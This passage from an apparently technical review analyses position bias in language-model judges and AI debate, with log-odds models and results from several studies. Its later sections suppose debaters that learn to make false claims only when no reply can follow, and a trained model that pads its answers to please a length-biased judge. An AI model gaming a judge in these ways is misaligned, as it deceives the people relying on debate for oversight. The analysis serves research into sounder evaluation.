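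The model also explains why Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, while Llama 3.3 70B flipped far more often. Claude and Gemini were right on about 96% of JudgeBench pairs, so the correct answers stood out for them, but Llama was right on only 66%. GLM-5 fits less well, as it was right on 80% of JudgeBench pairs but still flipped 2.4 times as often there as on MT-Bench.

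### Small average biases and close cases

A test set that mixes easy and difficult pairs can make a judge look almost unbiased. Suppose a judge has a g of 0.5, and d is 4 on 90% of the pairs and 0.1 on the other 10%. It picks the first answer in 52% of all verdicts. A score of 0.02 would tie it with the seventh least biased of Norman and colleagues' 21 judges. But on the difficult pairs, it picks the first answer 62% of the time and the correct answer only 52% of the time.

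Pooling easy and difficult pairs also makes g look smaller than it is. If d is 4 on half the pairs and zero on the rest, a judge with a g of 0.5 is right 81% of the time in one order and 67% in the other. The formulas then give a g of 0.35. The estimates for real judges above are probably too low for the same reason. A test with an overall d of 1 or 2 can still include many questions on which the judge can't tell which answer is right.

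Close cases were a minority in Shi and colleagues' data. At least 12 of the 15 judges gave the same verdict in more than half of the MT-Bench comparisons, and fewer than 2% had no majority. But the MT-Bench answers came from models of very different ability, all compared with one fairly weak opponent. A developer testing whether a new version of a model is slightly better than the last one has mostly close pairs and can learn little from the easy ones.

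How hard a pair is to judge depends on the judge as well as the answers. Tan and colleagues had four models solve the JudgeBench questions and compared each model's score with its score as a judge. GPT-4o solved 54.6% and scored 56.6% as a judge, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and scored 64.3%. The two scores differed more within individual subjects. Claude solved 88% of the coding problems but scored only 64% when judging answers to them, whereas GPT-4o scored higher at judging mathematics (75%) than at solving it (59%). Judges therefore tend to have a low d on questions they couldn't answer themselves, and position influences their verdicts most on those questions.

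A model may find its own mistakes especially hard to recognise. Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All five models they tested scored lower on it, but Claude's score fell furthest, from 64.3% to 44.8%. So d is likely to be small when a model chooses between two of its own answers.

Debate is meant for questions that the judge can't answer alone, so d starts close to zero. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, model judges without any help were right 48% of the time, and the best of them reached 76% after a debate. If position had little effect on that figure, the debate raised d to about 1.15. If those judges had leaned towards the first side as strongly as the Brown participants seem to have done, with a g of 0.45, their accuracy after the debate would have been 83% when the correct side went first and 67% when it went second. With d at zero,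 before the debate, the same bias would have produced accuracies of 61% and 39%.

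## What swapping and randomizing order remove

Researchers who can't remove a judge's position bias can still make the contest fair to both sides by randomizing or swapping. Randomizing means judging each pair once in a random order, and swapping means judging it in both orders and combining the verdicts. With either method, a biased judge still makes more mistakes than an unbiased one with the same correctness strength. The log-odds model predicts how many more. These predictions are calculations rather than experimental results, and the simplest ones assume that g and d are the same for every pair.

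### One random order or both orders

Let p1 be the judge's accuracy when the correct answer comes first and p2 its accuracy when the correct answer comes second. In the model, p1 is s(d + g) and p2 is s(d − g). A random order makes the two cases equally likely, so the expected accuracy is (p1 + p2)/2.

With d = 1, this average is 73% for a judge with no position bias and 61% for a judge with g = 2. The biased judge is right 95% of the time when the correct answer comes first, but only 27% of the time when it comes second. Randomizing the order gives each answer the same chance of getting the better position, but the bias still lowers accuracy by 12 points because it causes more wrong verdicts when the correct answer comes second than it prevents when the correct answer comes first.

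Swapping gives two verdicts on each pair. If they disagree, the researcher can toss a coin. The final verdict is then correct with probability

p1p2 + ½[p1(1 − p2) + p2(1 − p1)] = (p1 + p2)/2

This is exactly the accuracy of a single verdict in a random order. The coin also puts as much chance into the result as the random order did, so the second verdict has bought nothing. Giving each side half a point when the verdicts disagree is better. The expected score is the same, but the score on each pair varies less. If m stands for (p1 + p2)/2 and the two verdicts are independent, the variances are

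one random order: m(1 − m)

both orders, with half points: [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)]/4

With d = 1 and g = 2, the per-pair variances are 0.238 and 0.060. Over 100 pairs, the standard error of the accuracy falls from 4.9 to 2.5 percentage points.

Swapping also doubles the number of verdicts, so it is fairer to compare it with judging 200 different pairs once each. If the pairs all come from the same two chatbots, the researcher can put each chatbot first in exactly half of them, which removes chance differences in how often each goes first. If one chatbot's answer is always better, with d = 1, the standard error is then also 2.5 points. If some questions are harder than others, 200 questions are also a better sample than 100. Swapping is therefore most useful when the number of pairs is fixed, as in a published benchmark, or when someone needs to know which verdicts depend on order.

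Two verdicts on the same pair shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence. *OSCAR* calculates confidence intervals that allow for the dependence between judgments of the same prompt. Kenton and colleagues first average the two results for each question, then calculate the interval from those averages.

### Keeping only verdicts that agree

A stricter rule is to discard every pair on which the two verdicts disagree. The odds that a surviving verdict is correct are p1p2 to (1 − p1)(1 − p2). In the log-odds model, the first order contributes a factor of e^(d + g) to these odds and the second a factor of e^(d − g). Their product is e^(2d), so g disappears and the accuracy of the surviving verdicts is s(2d). The bias affects only how many verdicts survive. These are the predictions for d = 1:

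| g | Accuracy in a random order | Pairs with the same verdict in both orders | Accuracy on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 61% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 58% | 88% |
| 1 | 69% | 50% | 88% |
| 2 | 61% | 29% | 88% |

Asking twice in the same order would not have this effect. With g = 2, a judge who gives the same verdict twice is almost always right when the correct answer comes first, but only 12% of the time when it comes second. Overall, 65% of those repeated verdicts are correct.

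The 88% figure assumes that the two verdicts are independent, and real judges fall well short of it. The larger Skywork judge on JudgeBench had a d of 0.70 and a g of 0.26. If its verdicts had been independent, it would have agreed with itself on 55% of the pairs and been right on 80% of those. It actually agreed with itself on 82% and was right on 70% of those, compared with an average accuracy of 67% across both orders. Reversing the order didn't change its verdict on most pairs, including many that it got wrong.

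Training a judge to be consistent can make agreement between the two orders a weaker sign that its verdict is right. Among the 8-billion-parameter judges described earlier, verdicts that stayed the same in both orders were right 65% of the time after ordinary training on both orders, but 62% of the time after training that rewarded consistency.

The pairs discarded because the two verdicts disagree are mostly close ones, so an accuracy of 70% or 88% applies to an easier set of pairs than the researcher started with. Tossing a coin for the discarded pairs gives every pair a winner, but it brings the accuracy back to (p1 + p2)/2.

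### Averaging log-odds

If the judge reports probabilities, the researcher can average the log-odds of the two verdicts. The log-odds of choosing the correct answer are d + g when it comes first and d − g when it comes second, so their average is d. *BayesJudge* proves the corresponding result for judges that can also declare a tie. The tendency to declare ties cancels out because it doesn't affect the odds of one answer against the other.

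Averaging the probabilities themselves works less well. A judge with d = 1 and g = 2 assigns the correct answer a probability of 95% in one order and 27% in the other. The average, 61%, still favors the correct answer, but it is lower than the 73% the same judge would assign without bias.

This shrinkage appears in real data from *OSCAR*, where swapping and averaging reduced the estimated sensitivity to quality to 54% of its position-adjusted value for Llama 4 Scout and 71% for Gemma 3n E4B, a small Google model. In the log-odds model, averaging on close pairs leaves 79% of the sensitivity when g is 1 and 42% when g is 2. The measures aren't identical, but the losses in *OSCAR* would roughly fit a g between 1 and 2.

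If one judge compares every pair of models in both orders, this shrinkage may leave the models' ranking unchanged. It matters more when researchers need to know the size of a lead, or when they combine several judges and give less weight to those that seem insensitive. A position term in the statistical model avoids the shrinkage but doesn't make the judge's preferences match people's. To bring them closer, Cai and colleagues first estimate the order effects, then use a limited number of human comparisons, and carry the uncertainty from both steps into the result.

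How well averaging works also depends on how the bias is spread across pairs. One judge might change its probability by 0.2 on every pair when the order changes. Another might not change on 80% of pairs but swing from 0 to 1 on the rest. The average change is 0.2 for both. The first judge's averaged probability still shows which answer it prefers, unless the pair is very close. For the second judge, a fifth of the pairs average to exactly 0.5, which shows no preference for either answer.

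Squaring the changes before averaging them separates the two judges, giving 0.04 for the first and 0.2 for the second. Wang and colleagues calculated both averages in their study of how to use a judge's whole distribution of verdicts. Judges that skipped written reasoning always had a lower squared average, even where their plain average was higher, so they had fewer extreme reversals.

Log-odds are very sensitive to small changes in probabilities near 0 or 1. Raising a probability from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, so a tiny error in a very confident verdict can outweigh a clear preference in the other order. Many services also return only the verdict, without the probability needed to calculate log-odds. *BayesJudge* had to estimate position bias from many swapped pairs because its judges gave labels rather than probabilities.

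### When the last word helps one side more

Averaging over both speaking orders cancels the effect of position only if both sides benefit equally from the better position. For example, if X and Y are equally good but speaking last adds 2 to X's log-odds of winning and nothing to Y's, X wins 88% of debates when it speaks last and 50% when Y does. The average log-odds still favour X by 1. In general, if speaking last adds a to X's log-odds and b to Y's, averaging leaves X with a log-odds advantage of (a − b)/2.

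A false claim that nobody can answer could create this kind of imbalance. Suppose, as before, that Bob ends the holiday debate with a false claim about expedited passports. If Alice speaks last, she has no equally useful lie to tell because the facts are on her side. Say that being right adds 1 to Alice's log-odds of winning, that speaking last adds nothing, and that Bob speaking last lowers them by 2. Her log-odds are then 1 when she speaks last, so she wins 73% of the time, and 1 − 2 = −1 when Bob does, so she wins 27% of the time.

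After swapping, the two sides are exactly even. A researcher who fitted the log-odds model to these results would find d to be zero and the advantage of speaking last to be 1, and might conclude that the judge couldn't tell who was right. If Bob's lie were worth more than 2, the average would favour the wrong side, and running more debates would only make that result look more certain.

Two orders aren't enough to detect the imbalance. Log-odds of 1 and −1 could mean that Bob benefits more from the last word, or that neither side has a better case and both benefit equally. A third format that gives neither side the last word would help distinguish these explanations. So would a large set of debates with known answers, if it showed that sides arguing for wrong answers gain more from speaking last than sides arguing for right ones.

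Printing the same debate in reverse doesn't help either, because Bob's claim stays unanswered. Only a new debate gives Alice the last word.

Some evidence suggests that unchecked claims help the wrong side more. Khan and colleagues compared debates with and without the program that checked quotations. Judges were less accurate when the debaters could only argue, which the researchers attributed to the dishonest side being able to lie more easily. Judges were more accurate when they saw only quotations than when they saw both quotations and arguments.

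The researchers also examined the debates that human judges got wrong, which were 12% of the total. In 26% of these, the correct side hadn't responded adequately to its opponent's arguments. The correct side used evidence poorly in 67%, and some debates had both problems. The researchers didn't record whether the unanswered arguments came in the last round.

A chance to reply doesn't always help. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had picked the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't act on it.

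### Both orders in debate experiments

Khan and colleagues recommend judging every debate in both orders. Kenton and colleagues tested this and found that it made no significant difference to average accuracy and slightly reduced variance. They concluded that randomizing the order is enough, which halves the number of judgments needed.

The two teams' single-order baselines differed. Kenton and colleagues learned from Khan and colleagues that the latter's single-order runs always put the correct answer first. A judge with d = 1 and g = 0.5 would score 82% in such a run and 72% when averaged over both orders. Swapping would lower this judge's score by 10 points only because it removes the inflation from always putting the correct answer first. Khan and colleagues gave this inflation as a reason for swapping. In Kenton and colleagues' single-order runs, the correct answer came first or second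 at random, so the same judge would average 72% with or without swapping.

The result from Kenton and colleagues is therefore what the formula (p1 + p2)/2 predicts for any judge, however biased. They also found that using both orders didn't change the average position of the chosen answer (scored 1 for first and 2 for second). This is also expected, because neither using both orders nor randomizing the order reduced the judges' position bias. If a judge picks the first answer 60% of the time, the average position is 1.4 whether each question appears once in a random order or twice in opposite orders.

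The small reduction in variance is more informative. If the two verdicts on each question had been independent, using both would have at least halved the variance. The smaller reduction suggests that the judges tended to get the same questions right or wrong in both orders, as the Skywork judge did.

To produce the reverse order, Khan and colleagues swapped the places of finished speeches, while Kenton and colleagues generated a new debate. Swapping is better for measuring position bias because the words stay the same, but a new debate is better for averaging out luck, since a debater who missed a good argument the first time may find it the second.

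A comparison of two debaters also has to balance which answer each one defends, because one answer may be easier to defend. Khan and colleagues had the debaters swap answers and averaged the results. If each debate is also judged in both display orders, a full comparison takes two debates and four verdicts per question.

### Both orders in essay scoring

The benefit of swapping was also small when language models compared student essays. In *LCES*, Shibata and Miyamura (2025) had five models read pairs of essays and decide which was better. The essays came from ASAP, a set written by American school students, and TOEFL11, a set written by people taking an English test. A small neural network turned thousands of verdicts into a score for each essay. The researchers measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement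 no better than chance.

| Judge | ASAP: verdicts that changed | ASAP: gain from swapping | TOEFL11: verdicts that changed | TOEFL11: gain from swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 42.8% | 0.006 | 51.4% | 0.026 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.8% | 0.005 | 39.0% | 0.020 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 0.009 | 23.8% | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.8% | −0.003 | 10.5% | −0.006 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 0.004 | 17.0% | −0.003 |

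Swapping raised agreement with human scores by at most 0.026, for a judge that changed its verdict on half the pairs. GPT-4o-mini agreed slightly less after swapping on both sets, and GPT-4o did on one. Shibata and Miyamura conclude that swapping generally helps more when a judge is less consistent. That holds for TOEFL11, but on ASAP the most inconsistent judge gained less than Llama 3.1 8B. Differences of a few thousandths may also be due to chance.

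The gains were small partly because the researchers drew their pairs at random from all the ordered pairs, so an essay was about as likely to come first as second even without swapping. Each essay's score also depends on many comparisons, so much of the position bias averages out. This experiment, too, therefore compared randomizing with swapping, and swapping used twice as many verdicts. Using those extra verdicts to judge new pairs might have helped more, since GPT-4o's scores became more accurate as the number of pairs grew.

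The rule for combining verdicts may explain why some judges did worse. Shibata and Miyamura record a tie unless the two verdicts match exactly. If a judge prefers one essay in the first order and calls the pair equal in the second, that essay gets 0.5 instead of 0.75, the average of the two verdicts. For a fairly consistent judge, the lost information about quality could outweigh the reduction in position bias.

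When the two orders produce different verdicts, recording a tie hides whether the judge finds the answers equally good or strongly prefers one position. Forbidding ties creates a different problem, as *BayesJudge* shows. If a judge that has to choose picks answer X 60% of the time, it might never see the answers as equal, or it might see them as equal half the time and otherwise prefer X by three to two. The choices look the same in both cases. The safest approach is to let the judge declare ties and to store both original verdicts.

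### More than two options

Swapping works for pairs because two items have only two orders. A judge that grades a single answer may choose from a list of scores, and it may favour scores at particular places in that list. Reversing a list of five scores is not enough to remove this effect, because the third score stays in the same place. For five scores, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) uses ten runs per answer, arranged so that every score appears exactly twice in each position.

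Ranking several answers at once is harder still, because six answers can appear in 720 orders. Wang and colleagues found the most position bias when judges wrote out a full ranking directly and the least when they first compared the answers in pairs.

Pairwise verdicts can conflict even if order has no effect, because a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Feng and colleagues count how many verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking of six answers. Judging every pair in both orders gives 30 verdicts per question. For the graduate students on the hard set, an average of 6.5 verdicts would have to change. Since 33% of the 15 pairs got different verdicts in the two orders, at least 5 of those changes were needed to make the orders agree. The other 1.5 or so come from contradictions between pairs, which swapping can't resolve.

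### Position bias in a training reward

When a judge's verdicts are used to train a model, randomizing the order prevents a constant position bias from rewarding any particular kind of answer, because an answer's content doesn't affect its position. But the bias still makes the reward a weaker guide to quality. With d = 1, the correct answer's lead over the wrong one falls from 46 percentage points (73% to 27%) with an unbiased judge to 22 points (61% to 39%) when g = 2.

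Training has to detect this smaller difference among noisier verdicts. By the usual measure, the squared difference divided by the variance, it would need about five times as many verdicts from the biased judge as from an unbiased one to learn the same amount. Judging each pair in both orders, and giving each side half a point when the two verdicts disagree, would reduce this to about 2.7 times as many. These figures assume that all the pairs are equally hard and the verdicts are independent.

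A fixed order can be worse than a random one, even if it favours the model in training. Suppose the judge compares each new answer with the same reference answer. One new answer is as good as the reference (d = 0) and another is better (d = 1). An unbiased judge would prefer the equal answer to the reference 50% of the time and the better one 73% of the time. If new answers always come first and g is 2, these rates rise to 88% and 95%, and the gap between them shrinks from 23 percentage points to 7. Randomizing the order widens the gap to 11 points, and averaging the log-odds of both orders restores it to 23.

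A judge often chooses between several answers from the same model, which tend to be close in quality. Feng and colleagues built their hard set to imitate this. They think the greater inconsistency on it could be a problem for training with such judges, but they didn't train a model on the verdicts.

Training only on pairs with consistent verdicts would remove much of the noise, but also most of the close pairs, which a good model can learn the most from. It would also keep the errors that don't depend on order, which may do more damage because more data doesn't average them out. For example, Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo favoured debaters who wrote longer speeches. Swapping the order doesn't remove this preference, and a model trained on the verdicts could learn to pad its answers.

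Position bias does less harm when all the candidates appear in the same position. In Khan and colleagues' method of choosing the most persuasive of 16 speeches, each candidate appeared beside the same placeholder for the opponent's speech. A constant bias adds the same amount to every candidate's log-odds, so it can't change which one wins. In one of their examples, two candidates' probabilities of about 99.98% and 95% differ by only 5 points, but their log-odds are far apart, at 8.8 and 3.0.

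### Debaters who can learn their place

A debater can adapt to its place in a way that the author of a separate answer can't. It could learn, for instance, to make a bold claim only when the opponent has no chance to reply. Imagine a claim that adds 1 to a debater's log-odds if it goes unanswered and subtracts 2 if the opponent answers it. Against an equal opponent who never uses such claims, the debater's results would be:

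| Strategy | Wins when speaking last | Wins when speaking first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never make the claim | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always make it | 73% | 12% | 43% |
| Make it only when speaking last | 73% | 50% | 62% |

Keeping debaters from knowing their place in the order removes the reward for the third strategy, because they then have to choose between the first two. Randomizing who speaks last doesn't remove it if they still know their place. In a sequential debate, the second speaker can see that the opponent has already spoken, but the researcher can hide the number of rounds so that the speaker doesn't know whether a reply will follow. Making the claim then helps the speaker only if the chance of no reply is above 62%.

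If both debaters learned the third strategy, the advantage of speaking last would rise from 0 to 1 during training, and an estimate made before training would not include this increase. Swapping would still cancel the advantage if the true and false sides gained equally from such claims. If the false side gained more, part of the advantage would remain after swapping, as in the passport example.

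Khan and colleagues' debaters had no simple way to learn their position, because their instructions didn't mention positions and each debater saw a version of the transcript in which its own speeches came first. In Kenton and colleagues' setup, the debater named Alice always came first, so a trained debater could learn to argue differently under each name.

Neither team trained debaters using the judge's verdicts as a reward. Kenton and colleagues call this training the most immediate next step and warn that it could change their findings. They mention promising results from Anthropic in 2023 with debaters trained by reinforcement learning, but don't say whether speaking order mattered in that work.

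Their comparison of sequential and simultaneous turns is a weak test of what a trained debater might do with the last word, because each debater wrote only one speech per turn. In their main experiments, each debater wrote four speeches per turn and a model chose the most persuasive, as a rough substitute for training.
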